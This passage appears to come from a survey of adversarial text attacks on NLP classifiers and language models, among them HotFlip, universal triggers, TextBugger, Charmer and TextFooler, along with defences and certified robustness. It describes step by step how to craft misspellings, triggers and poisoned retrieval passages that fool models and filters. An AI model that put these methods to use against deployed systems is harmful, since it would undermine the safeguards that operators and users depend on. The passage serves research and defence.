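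HotFlip succeeded on more than 90% of the articles even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only wrong labels that the classifier assigned with at least 0.9 confidence. When they required a confidence of 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Around 80% of its edits were replacements, and deletions were twice as common as insertions. Greedy search did worse, especially at producing confident mistakes.

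The word vectors may explain why so few edits were enough. Changing "local" to "loral" produced a vector whose nearest neighbours included "moral" and "coral" but not "local". The vector for "past" with an exclamation mark inside it was close to those for "pasturing" and "pastor". A character-level model produces a vector for any string, even a meaningless one, and Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that this vector can easily be close to that of an unrelated word.

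The HotFlip paper tested whether people could still label altered articles correctly. It took 600 articles that the classifier had labelled correctly, successfully attacked half of them with HotFlip and had at least three crowd workers label each one. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on clean articles and 85.71% on altered ones, so the edits rarely hid the topic from people. The test did not measure whether readers noticed the edits, and some are easy to spot, such as the capital letter in the middle of "oBposition".

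### Gradient edits against random edits

Most of HotFlip's effect came from how it chose edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared it with Key*, a black-box attack that makes random character changes and queries the classifier with the results. Key* extends keyboard noise by allowing any character in the alphabet as a replacement. Key* succeeded far less often.

The same difference appeared in adversarial training, which adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data during training. Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the characters in each training text. To save time, they made only replacements, all at once from a single gradient. For comparison, they trained one model on random Key* edits and another on noise added directly to the letters' embeddings, which corresponds to no real text. They then attacked each model with HotFlip's beam search, again using only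 replacements.

| Training | Errors on clean articles | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random edits (Key*) | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip edits | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip edits made the model much more resistant to attack and slightly more accurate on clean articles, while training on random edits barely helped. Accuracy under attack was about 2% after ordinary training, 4% after training on random edits and 28% after training on HotFlip edits, if the success rates count only articles that the model first labelled correctly. The model trained on HotFlip edits still failed on most articles under attack, partly because the beam search used in testing was stronger than the quick method used in training.

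These results don't show how many harmful edits HotFlip missed. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) answered that question by limiting the permitted edits to a set small enough to search completely. Each character could change only to one neighbour on the keyboard, with up to three such typos in a film-review sentence and two in a news article. That still allowed up to 1.4 million versions of a single review. The table gives the percentage of texts classified correctly without typos, with the typos HotFlip chose, and under every permitted combination of typos.

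| Training | Reviews: clean | HotFlip | All typos | News: clean | HotFlip | All typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| Random typos | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 | 88.4 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| HotFlip typos | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| Verifiable training | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

On film reviews, HotFlip seriously underestimated the model's weakness to typos. The model trained on HotFlip typos looked almost immune, with 74.9% accuracy under HotFlip's attack, but the exhaustive search reduced its accuracy to 25.8%. One typo that HotFlip missed changed "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" and switched the predicted label from negative to positive. On news articles, most of the gain from training on HotFlip typos remained under the exhaustive search.

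A person could make any of these slips. With ordinary training, about 87% of the reviews that the model first labelled correctly could be changed by some combination of up to three slips so that the model got them wrong. A typist would rarely make one of those combinations by chance.

Verifiable training, the method in the table's last row, calculates a range for each number inside the network that contains every value the permitted typos could produce. It carries these ranges through to the output and trains the network to prefer the correct label even in the worst case. This lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by 5.6 points. Huang and colleagues used only shallow networks and only replacements, and they expected the ranges to become too wide to be useful in deeper networks.

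The benefit of training on HotFlip edits instead of random ones depends on the task and the type of edit. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) reports another exhaustive test on AG's News, with up to two swaps and two neighbouring-key replacements near the start of each article. Accuracy was 60.1% after ordinary training, 68.2% after training on random edits and 84.9% after training on HotFlip edits. On film reviews, with one swap and one replacement, the accuracies were 23.0%, 28.2% and 34.8%. With insertions in place of swaps, training on random edits worked as well as training on HotFlip edits, with accuracies of 33.8% and 33.4%.

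*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) extended guarantees to insertions and deletions. Its method calculates the most a single edit can change the gap between the correct label's score and the next highest score. If the gap is 2.5 and one edit can change it by at most 1, no two edits can change the label. On AG's News, the method guaranteed a correct answer for 38.80% of articles after any single edit and 13.93% after any two. The true shares may be higher, since the method assumes the worst case at every layer. It applies only to convolutional networks, which are much simpler than current language models.

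### The same comparison in translation

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou applied HotFlip to character-level translation, using TED talks and the same type of network as the charCNN system that Belinkov and Bisk tested with natural errors. They added swaps of neighbouring letters to the original method's three edits and compared edits chosen from the gradient with random ones.

When they altered every word once, the choice of edit mattered little, because an error in every word ruins the translation anyway. Gradient-chosen replacements lowered the BLEU score for French to 4.3, and random replacements lowered it to 7.0. For German, random replacements did slightly more damage, lowering the score to 4.7, compared with 4.9 for gradient-chosen ones.

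The gradient was much more useful for precise goals. In one experiment, the attacker tried to remove a particular word from the translation and leave the rest intact. Successful attacks on French changed 1.9 characters on average with the gradient and 7.7 without it. Using the gradient also took about a quarter as many queries, but the extra backward passes made the running times similar. In another experiment, the attacker tried to replace one word of the translation with another. A garbled spelling of "Psychotherapeut" changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in a sentence about a man named Bob Childs. Ebrahimi and colleagues consider such changes more dangerous than general nonsense, and cite a wrongful arrest in 2017 after Facebook's system translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them".

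They also tested whether gradient edits prepare a model for natural errors. For this they mixed replacements, insertions, deletions and swaps in the proportions found in the lists of collected misspellings, where these four operations account for 64–80% of the errors. One model trained on random edits of these kinds and another on edits chosen with the gradient. These are the BLEU scores for French:

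| Training text | Clean | Natural errors | Keyboard noise | Random edits | Gradient edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37.5 | 19.2 | 12.1 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Natural errors | 26.4 | 33.2 | 11.2 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Random edits | 34.5 | 21.6 | 28.5 | 32.6 | 13.6 |
| Gradient edits | 37.2 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 31.9 |
| Gradient edits, natural errors and scrambled words | 37.8 | 30.3 | 29.4 | 32.0 | 30.0 |

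The model trained on gradient edits handled random edits as well as the model trained on random edits, which did worse on gradient edits. Some of the gap in the last column comes from the test itself. The test added gradient edits to text that already contained the kind of noise used in training, except for the model trained on gradient edits, where it added them to clean text.

Training on random or gradient edits helped modestly with natural errors, which had lowered the score by 18.4 points. Random edits recovered 2.4 of those points, and gradient edits recovered 4.5. The order was the same in German and Czech. As in Belinkov and Bisk's experiment, training on the natural errors themselves recovered far more, 14 points, but lowered the score on clean text. The mixture in the last row avoided that loss and kept most of the gain. Gradient edits are more useful for training than random ones,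 but they don't replace examples of the mistakes people make. Training with gradient edits took about three times as long as ordinary training.

### Swapping whole words

HotFlip also works on word-level models, with a one-hot vector for each word in the vocabulary. The score is the same, but validity is harder to preserve, because changing "good" to "bad" in a film review changes the correct label. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a replacement only under three conditions:

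- The cosine similarity between the two words' embeddings had to exceed 0.8.
- Both words had to be the same part of speech.
- The original word could not be a stop word, such as "the" or "of", and the new word could not be another form of the original, such as "films" for "film".

With these rules and at most two replacements, HotFlip produced only 41 adversarial examples for a film-review classifier, 2% of the test sentences it had labelled correctly. One replaced "good" with "terrific" in a sentence calling "Enigma" a good name for a deliberately obtuse film, which changed the label to positive. Another replaced "exudes" with "infuses" in a sentence saying an actor "exudes none of the charm" of others, which passes the three tests but isn't quite idiomatic English. Looser rules would have allowed many more replacements, so the low success rate doesn't show that word-level models are robust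 in general.

*OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) reversed HotFlip to create training data for voice assistants and similar systems. It replaced the most important word in a request with a dissimilar word that raised the loss as little as possible. The new request usually meant something different, but the model still gave it the old label. Training on such requests helped the model recognise others it should reject.

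### Universal triggers

HotFlip normally searches for new edits for each text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) uses HotFlip's score to find one short sequence of words that causes errors when added to almost any text. Anyone can then use the sequence without access to the model.

Their formula uses embeddings instead of one-hot vectors. A network turns a one-hot vector into an embedding by looking up the word's row in a table, so by the chain rule the derivative for word b is its embedding e(b) multiplied by the gradient at the embedding layer. HotFlip's difference between two derivatives then becomes

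(e(b) − e(a)) · ∇L,

where the gradient is now taken with respect to the embedding of the current word a. Wallace and colleagues use the loss for the wrong label they want the model to give, so they look for the lowest score instead of the highest. They also average the gradient over a batch of texts. The search starts from a sequence such as "the the the", finds the best candidates for each position, and runs the model on them to see which ones lower the loss most.

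For a film-review classifier, the search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Placing these three words before positive reviews lowered the model's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger lowered it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%. Wallace and colleagues had excluded words that express an opinion, so the triggers should not have changed a review's correct label.

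Triggers were even more effective on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for the same task as XNLI. Placing "nobody" before the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the true implications as contradictions. The same trigger also worked on a model that Wallace and colleagues had not used in the search, reducing its accuracy on these pairs from 90.9% to 0.5%. They trace this to the dataset, where "nobody" occurs mostly in contradictions, so different models learn the same shortcut. These figures somewhat overstate the models' errors, because the second sentence may no longer follow from the first once "nobody" is added.

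HotFlip attacks transfer less reliably between search models. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) used HotFlip to write 50-token passages that search models rank highly for many different queries. The passages worked poorly against models other than the one used to create them. Averaging the query embeddings before computing the gradient cut the time per passage from about four hours to 15 minutes.

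Most triggers are also easy to detect because they make no sense. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes a follow-up method that generates triggers resembling ordinary phrases.

The embedding form of the score is also useful for subword models, where changing one letter can change several tokens and there are no one-hot letter inputs to differentiate with respect to. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) list every version of a training text with one changed character and compute the embeddings of each. They then use the gradient to choose the version that should raise the loss most, and train on it. They tested this on DeBERTa-v3, a subword model, using 1,000 training examples from a task that asks how two words are related. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 65.1% on words with a missing letter and from 56.8% to 62.8%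 on words with swapped letters, while accuracy on clean text stayed near 90%.

Adding random noise to the embeddings gave almost no improvement on either kind of error. Cohen and colleagues explain that in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the gradient, so a small step along it hardly changes the loss.

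## Character attacks that only query the model, and spelling correction as a defence

HotFlip's gradient score needs one-hot letter inputs, which subword models don't have. BERT's tokeniser keeps "boston" as one token but splits "bosfon" into "bo", "sf" and "on". The gradient at the "boston" token estimates the effect of small changes to that token's embedding, so it doesn't measure the effect of replacing the token with three others. Most character attacks on subword models therefore don't use gradients. They misspell the text, query the model and keep the edits that lower its confidence.

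### A gradient for pieces of words

*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) searches over tokens instead of letters so that it can still use the gradient. Its attack uses the gradient to find the most important words and splits each into at least three pieces, even if the tokeniser would leave the word whole. It keeps the first and last pieces and replaces the ones in the middle. To choose a replacement, it uses Gumbel-softmax to give each token in the vocabulary a weight. It feeds the model the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and then samples a token according to those weights. Penalties favour tokens that look like the original and have the same length, which produces misspellings such as "econ0my".

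On AG's News, this lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2%, with an average edit distance of 17.3. The edits also lowered human accuracy, from 90.3% to 80.8%, when three people labelled a sample of the articles.

The finished text has to go through the tokeniser again, which may not reproduce the pieces the attack chose. For example, the attack builds "boslon" from "bo", "sl" and "on", but the tokeniser splits it into "bos" and "lon". This happened to 31.2% of the altered words but caused only 3% of attacks to fail.

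### Misspelling the words that matter most

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced DeepWordBug, an attack that needs only the model's confidence scores. It first ranks the words in a text by importance. One ranking rule replaces each word in turn with the marker for unknown words and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Another cuts the text off after a word and compares the model's output with and without that word. DeepWordBug then misspells each of the highest-ranked words by swapping, substituting, deleting or inserting a random letter.

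With up to 30 edits, DeepWordBug lowered a word-level classifier's accuracy on AG's News from 90.5% to 24.8%. Misspelling randomly chosen words lowered it only to 89.3%, so DeepWordBug's ranking of words accounts for nearly all of the effect. But 30 edits is a high limit for articles that average about 40 words.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) uses the model to choose the misspelling as well. It classifies each sentence separately to find the most important ones, then deletes each word in them in turn to see how much it contributes. For each important word it generates five alterations, such as these for "foolish": "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly". It tries all five and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most.

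Li and colleagues used TextBugger to attack ten sentiment classifiers, most of them commercial services, with altered IMDB film reviews. TextBugger succeeded on every review it tried against Amazon's and Microsoft's services, while DeepWordBug succeeded on 68.1% against Amazon's and 56.3% against Microsoft's. Against Amazon's service, TextBugger changed 1.2% of the words, or two to three words in an average review. People still correctly recognised 94.9% of TextBugger's altered texts.

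### How Charmer chooses an edit

DeepWordBug and TextBugger try only a few misspellings of each word, so they can miss the most damaging one. Charmer, the attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, searches more thoroughly by first choosing a position in the text and then a character.

1. Charmer puts a test character, normally a space, in place of each character and in each gap, and queries the model each time. For "good", putting the space in the middle gap gives "go od", and putting it in place of the first "o" gives "g od". If a position already holds a space, Charmer deletes it instead.
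2. Charmer keeps the n positions where the test did most damage, normally 20. At each of them it tries every character in the alphabet, as well as a deletion, and keeps the single most damaging edit.

An edit's damage is how much it raises the difference between the highest score of any wrong label and the score of the correct one. The model's answer is wrong once this difference is above zero. If the best edit doesn't raise it above zero, Charmer repeats both steps on the edited text, up to k edits in total. It tests all the positions again each time because one edit can change which positions matter.

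For a text of |S| characters and an alphabet of Γ characters, each edit takes (2|S| + 1) + n(Γ + 1) queries, where n is the number of positions chosen for a full search. For a film-review sentence with 214 positions and an alphabet of 26 letters, choosing 20 positions takes 214 + 20 × 27 = 754 queries, compared with almost 5,800 for trying every edit. The method relies on other characters doing harm in the same positions as the test character. In an experiment with BERT and a single edit, 20 positions chosen this way worked far better than 20 random ones, and adding more positions helped little.

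Charmer still makes many queries. A news article of 240 characters has 481 positions, so each edit takes about 1,000 queries. For comparison, Liu and colleagues counted an average of 319 queries per article for DeepWordBug and 357 for TextFooler. Making this many queries matters little to someone testing their own model, but on a paid service it could be expensive or attract attention.

### Charmer against other attacks

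Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer with the near-synonym attack TextFooler and with TextGrad, which uses gradients to choose replacement tokens. They also included an attack from *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019), listed in the table as inner-letter search. This attack repeatedly tries every permitted edit to the inner letters of words and makes the best one.

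The attacks targeted BERT, trained separately on AG's News, on the film-review sentences of SST-2, and on MNLI, a set of English sentence pairs for the same task as XNLI. Charmer could make up to 20 edits on AG's News and 10 on the other two. On MNLI, the attacks altered only the second sentence of each pair. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, embedded the original and altered texts, and similarity is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings.

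| Dataset and attack | Success rate | Edit distance | Similarity | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 95.2% | 17.2 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| SST-2, TextGrad | 94.0% | 21.6 | 0.75 | 19.9 |
| SST-2, inner-letter search | 90.9% | 2.2 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
| SST-2, Charmer | 100% | 1.5 | 0.90 | 1.3 |
| AG's News, TextFooler | 79.0% | 53.2 | 0.84 | 3.8 |
| AG's News, TextGrad | 85.9% | 55.4 | 0.77 | 8.0 |
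| AG's News, inner-letter search | 90.0% | 6.3 | 0.86 | 49.5 |
| AG's News, Charmer | 98.5% | 3.7 | 0.95 | 8.7 |
| MNLI, TextFooler | 92.3% | 9.8 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| MNLI, TextGrad | 93.7% | 10.0 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| MNLI, inner-letter search | 57.6% | 1.3 | 0.83 | 4.5 |
| MNLI, Charmer | 100% | 1.1 | 0.85 | 1.5 |

Charmer had the highest success rate and similarity on all three datasets. Edit distance is less informative for TextFooler and TextGrad, because replacing a single word can take a dozen letter edits. Inner-letter search is a better comparison because both it and Charmer edit letters. Charmer needed fewer edits and much less time than inner-letter search, and its advantage in success rate was largest on MNLI. Part of that advantage probably comes from its freedom to edit any character.

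A faster version of Charmer keeps only the single best position at each step. It took 3.1 seconds per article on AG's News and succeeded on 95.9% of articles, with an average of 4.9 edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also used it on Llama 2-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023. They put the text inside a prompt and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each possible label as the next word. The attack succeeded on 95.5% of SST-2 sentences with an average of 2.6 edits, while TextFooler succeeded on 85.8% with an average of 20.9.

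High similarity is only indirect evidence that the altered texts are valid. A single-character edit can change "not" to "now", and on MNLI that one word can determine whether two sentences contradict each other. Some of Charmer's successes on MNLI may therefore not be mistakes by the model, and we can't determine how many from a similarity score computed by another neural network.

### Correcting the spelling first

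One defence is to correct the text before classifying it. Pruthi and colleagues built a word recogniser for this purpose and trained it on film reviews with randomly inserted errors. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, then uses the rest of the sentence to predict the intended word. Swapping two inner letters doesn't change this representation, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" are represented identically.

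The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It can leave any other word as typed, pass it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or replace it with "a", which carries no sentiment. The table shows how BERT performed on film-review sentences with each of these options when an attacker could make the one or two most harmful edits it could find.

| Rule for unknown words | Words recognised wrongly | Sensitivity | Clean accuracy | One edit | Two edits |
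|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recogniser | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Leave as typed | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Consult the second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The most accurate recogniser did not give the best protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by what they call sensitivity, which they measured by making every permitted edit to one word and dividing the number of different inputs that reached the classifier by the number of edits. Replacing unknown words with "a" gives the wrong word more often than consulting the second recogniser, but it leaves the attacker fewer different inputs to try.

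The same reasoning explains why BERT was more fragile than a simpler word-level classifier. One edit lowered the word-level classifier's accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6%, about half as large a drop as BERT's. A word-level model represents most misspellings of "beautiful" the same way, but BERT splits each of them differently, which gives the attacker many more chances to change the prediction.

These attacks edited only the inner letters of words and left stop words and words of fewer than four letters alone. These limits are based on research showing that people can read words with jumbled inner letters. The edits seem to have preserved meaning. In a check of 50 successfully attacked reviews, 48 kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

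### Giving a word and its typos the same code

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) tried to leave the attacker almost no options. They sorted the 100,000 most frequent words into clusters and replaced each word in a text with a code, the most frequent member of its cluster, rather than trying to recover the intended word. A typo gets the same code as the most frequent word it could have come from. They then trained and ran BERT on these codes.

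This method has trouble with words that share a possible typo. "Aet" could be a misspelling of "at" or "abet", so unless both words are in the same cluster, the typo has the wrong code for at least one of them. Putting all such words together would give almost complete protection, but it would also merge common words that the classifier needs to tell apart, such as "at" and "about". The better version merges clusters only when the gain in protection outweighs the loss of information, and it avoids merging frequent words.

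Jones and colleagues allowed one edit in every word of a text, as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. Under this rule, even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions. But most of these produce the same encoding, and for 66% of SST-2 sentences all permitted versions do. This makes it practical to run the classifier on every encoding of a text and compute its exact worst-case accuracy. For the other systems in the table, the accuracies under attack come from a limited search, so their true worst-case accuracy is probably lower.

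| System | SST-2: clean | SST-2: attacked | MNLI: clean | MNLI: attacked | RTE: clean | RTE: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8% | 8.7% | 84.6% | 0.7% | 71.1% | 1.8% |
| BERT with word recogniser | 89.6% | 53.2% | 75.9% | 23.0% | 54.9% | 21.3% |
| BERT with robust encodings | 83.1% | 80.7% | 69.1% | 62.8% | 59.2% | 49.8% |

Robust encodings lost little accuracy under attack, but their clean accuracy was already much lower, by 10.7 points on SST-2 and 15.5 points on MNLI. Their 49.8% accuracy on RTE, another inference task, is about what guessing would achieve, since RTE has only two labels. Merging words seems to do more harm when the answer depends on exact wording than when it depends on general sentiment.

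### When the attacker breaks the rules

Both defences performed well against attackers who followed five rules: don't edit the same word twice, don't change a word's first letter, don't change its last letter, skip words of fewer than four letters, and use only lower-case English letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested how much the defences depended on these rules. They used Charmer to attack BERT on SST-2 with each defence in place, dropping one rule at a time.

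| Rule dropped | Success against word recogniser | Success against robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Skip short words | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| Edit no word twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Leave last letters alone | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Leave first letters alone | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Use only lower-case English letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

Robust encodings stopped almost every attack when the attacker had to follow all the rules, but allowing other characters was enough to defeat them. One likely reason is that the attacker could then insert spaces. Both defences split text into words at spaces, so they treat "aw ful" as two words, neither of which is a permitted typo of "awful". TextBugger was inserting spaces in 2018, before either defence existed.

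The guarantee from robust encodings still holds for the edits it covers. But someone trying to get past a filter has no reason to follow restrictions on edits, and a defence tested only under those restrictions can look much stronger than it is. Without them, the Charmer attack needed an average of 1.28 edits against the word recogniser, fewer than the 1.47 it needed against BERT with no defence.

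The rules serve a purpose, since changing a first letter can turn one word into another. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that a sentence can keep its overall meaning even if one word becomes unreadable. The table gives this some support, because dropping the rule about short words made almost no difference. It should have made a large difference if most successes came from changing small words such as "not".

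Charmer's developers consider adversarial training more promising than spelling correction. They trained BERT on SST-2 with one-edit Charmer attacks, using an objective that also penalises differences between the model's outputs on the clean and altered texts. The success rate of one-edit attacks fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.2%. Accuracy under attack therefore rose from about 33% to about 69%. Training on Charmer's edits gave no protection against TextFooler, which still succeeded 95% of the time, and training on TextGrad's token replacements made character attacks slightly more successful.

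Pruthi and colleagues had found that adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under one edit only from 45.8% to 47.0%. They repeatedly added a batch of successful attacks to the training data and retrained the model. The models learned those examples but still failed when the attack misspelt other words. The two experiments also differ in their training objectives and permitted edits, so comparing them doesn't show which factor caused the different results.

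### Guarantees without rules about letters

The 2025 certification method for convolutional networks by Abad Rocamora and colleagues doesn't depend on such rules, because it covers every insertion, deletion and replacement. Its limit on how far one edit can change the gap between the scores of the correct label y and another label z is a product of three factors:

G = ‖w(y) − w(z)‖ × M(K) × M(E).

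The first factor is the distance between the last layer's weights for the two labels. M(K) is the most that the convolutional layer can magnify a change in the embeddings, and M(E) is the furthest one edit can move them. For a replacement, M(E) is the largest distance between two characters' embeddings. For an insertion or deletion, it is the length of the longest embedding. The guaranteed number of edits is the smallest value of the gap divided by G across the wrong labels, rounded down.

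Ordinary training makes G too large to be useful. In one setting on SST-2, G was 129 and the method could not guarantee any answers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's own factor during training, which keeps G at or below 1. This makes some guarantees possible, but it lowered clean accuracy in the same setting from 87.2% to 66.6%.

On AG's News, clean accuracy was 74.8%, and the method guarantees 38.8% of answers against any single edit. Trying every possible edit showed that the classifier withstood them all on 62.1% of the articles, so the guarantee missed more than a third of the articles that no edit could break. Charmer's attack left 62.2% correct, so on this small network its shortcut of testing 20 positions found a harmful edit for almost every article that had one. The guarantee took about a hundredth of a second per article, compared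 with 29 seconds for trying every edit.

Longer texts were easier to certify, perhaps because one character makes up a smaller part of them. On 50 long articles from a fake-news dataset, one version of the classifier had 98.0% clean accuracy and guaranteed 75.3% of answers against any two edits, close to the 79.3% that remained correct under Charmer's attack. The method doesn't extend to models like BERT because it can't bound how far one letter can change the tokeniser's output, and because their layers have no fixed limit on how much they can magnify a change.

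Another approach works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's answers. *RS-Del* (2023) describes a system that makes many copies of a text, deletes each character with a fixed probability p, and counts the classifier's answer on each shortened copy as a vote. An attacker's edit can affect a copy only if the edited characters are not deleted. With r edits, a copy loses all of them with probability p^r, so the attacker can change at most a share 1 − p^r of the votes.

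Suppose p is 0.9 and the correct label gets 95% of the votes. Five edits can change at most 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% of the votes, which leaves the correct label with 54%, still a majority. Six edits could leave it with only 48%. The system estimates vote shares from a sample of copies, so its guarantee holds only with a chosen high probability. The classifier also has to work with nine tenths of the characters missing. *CERT-ED* (2024) derives a similar guarantee specifically for text classification.

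### Reading text as an image

Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *See the Text*, removed the tokeniser from the input side. Their method, SeeTok, draws the text as an image and passes it to the image encoder of an image-text model. They trained the model further to follow instructions presented this way. A misspelt word still looks much like the original, so its representation should change less than it would with a tokeniser.

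In one example, they compared a sentence about the morning sun with a version that began "Teh mornnig sun fltierd trough the teers". The similarity between the two was 0.53 with ordinary tokens and 0.90 with images. They then tested Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 3 billion parameters, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. When they shuffled, inserted, deleted and replaced characters at random, accuracy fell markedly less if the model read the questions as images. Accuracy also fell less with images when they replaced letters with lookalikes, such as "ê" for "e".

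On clean MMLU questions, however, SeeTok scored 52.5% and the ordinary model 61.9%. Guessing among the four answer options gives 25%, so SeeTok had less accuracy to lose, which may explain some of the difference in how much each model lost. On SST5, which sorts film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment, SeeTok outscored the ordinary model 44.4% to 28.8%, although its extra training may have helped.

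Xing and colleagues tested SeeTok on random noise, not on edits chosen by search. Charmer needs only a model's scores, so an attacker could use it against a model that reads images of text, just as they could against BERT. Random errors had little effect on the classifiers that DeepWordBug defeated, so SeeTok's results are weak evidence of how well it would withstand an attack like Charmer.

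## Replacing words with near-synonyms

An attacker who replaces "film" with "movie" leaves no misspelling for a spelling corrector to fix, but has to take more care to preserve the meaning, because few words have exact synonyms. Word-level HotFlip used strict rules to preserve meaning, and its attacks almost never succeeded. Two later attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, succeeded on most texts without using gradients, but researchers have since disputed how many of those successes are valid.

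### TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which needs only the model's confidence scores. It first ranks the words of a text by importance, deleting each one in turn and measuring how much the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the model's answer, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's importance score.

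One sentence TextFooler attacked was "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable", which BERT labelled negative with 84% confidence. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Word deleted | Probability of "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| "hardly" | 0.05 | 0.79 + 0.79 = 1.58 |
| "ho-hum" | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| "affair" | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| "watchable" | 0.90 | −0.06 |

Deleting "hardly" changes the label to positive, so the word's importance score has two parts. TextFooler removes stop words from the ranking and starts by replacing the most important remaining word.

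1. It lists up to 50 words whose embeddings are most similar to that of "hardly". The embeddings come from a set designed to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. Suppose the list includes "barely", "scarcely" and "just".
2. It keeps the candidates that are the same part of speech as the original. All three are adverbs.
3. It puts each candidate into the sentence, compares the result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, and drops candidates that score below a set similarity.
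4. It queries the model with the rest. If any of them change the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it makes the swap that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word.

In the real attack, TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT labelled "always watchable yet just memorable" positive with 99.8% confidence. The swap passed every filter, although many readers would also find the new sentence more favourable because "just memorable", unlike "hardly memorable", doesn't mean forgettable.

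### BERT-Attack

TextFooler's list of candidates for a word is the same in every sentence, so a replacement may not fit the context. In an example from Jin and colleagues, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Show" and "testify" can be synonyms, but not in this sentence.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead takes its candidates from BERT, a masked language model. Such a model is trained to predict hidden words, so it can produce words that suit the context. One copy of BERT produces the replacements, and another copy, trained as a classifier, is the target.

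BERT-Attack ranks words by replacing each one with BERT's mask token and measuring how far the classifier's score for the correct label falls. In the film-review sentence, "hardly" would probably rank first again.

To find candidates, however, BERT-Attack gives BERT the original sentence with no words hidden and takes the most likely words at each position, 48 by default. Li and colleagues explain this choice with the sentence "I like the cat". If "cat" is hidden, "dog" fits just as well, but if "cat" is left in place, BERT's suggestions stay closer to the original. Leaving every word in place also lets BERT produce candidates for all positions in a single pass.

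A word that fits a sentence does not necessarily mean the same as the word it replaces. Suppose BERT's suggestions for "hardly" in "always watchable yet hardly memorable" include "barely", "not" and "still". BERT-Attack removes stop words such as "not" and, in sentiment tasks, uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, which BERT often suggests. It then tries the remaining candidates and stops if one changes the classifier's label. "Still" could pass both filters, even though it turns the phrase into praise.

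When the tokeniser splits a word into pieces, BERT-Attack combines the candidates for each piece and keeps the combinations that BERT scores as most plausible. Two pieces with 48 candidates each give 2,304 combinations to rank.

### Results against BERT

Li and colleagues compared the two attacks on 1,000 test texts per dataset. Yelp contains customer reviews, and the fake-news dataset contains articles labelled real or fake. On SNLI and MNLI, the figures are for attacks on the second sentence of each pair. Cells with two values list TextFooler's first, then BERT-Attack's.

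| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% / 15.5% | 11.7% / 1.1% | 4,403 / 1,558 |
| Yelp | 95.6% | 6.6% / 5.1% | 12.8% / 4.1% | 743 / 273 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% / 11.4% | 6.1% / 4.4% | 1,134 / 454 |
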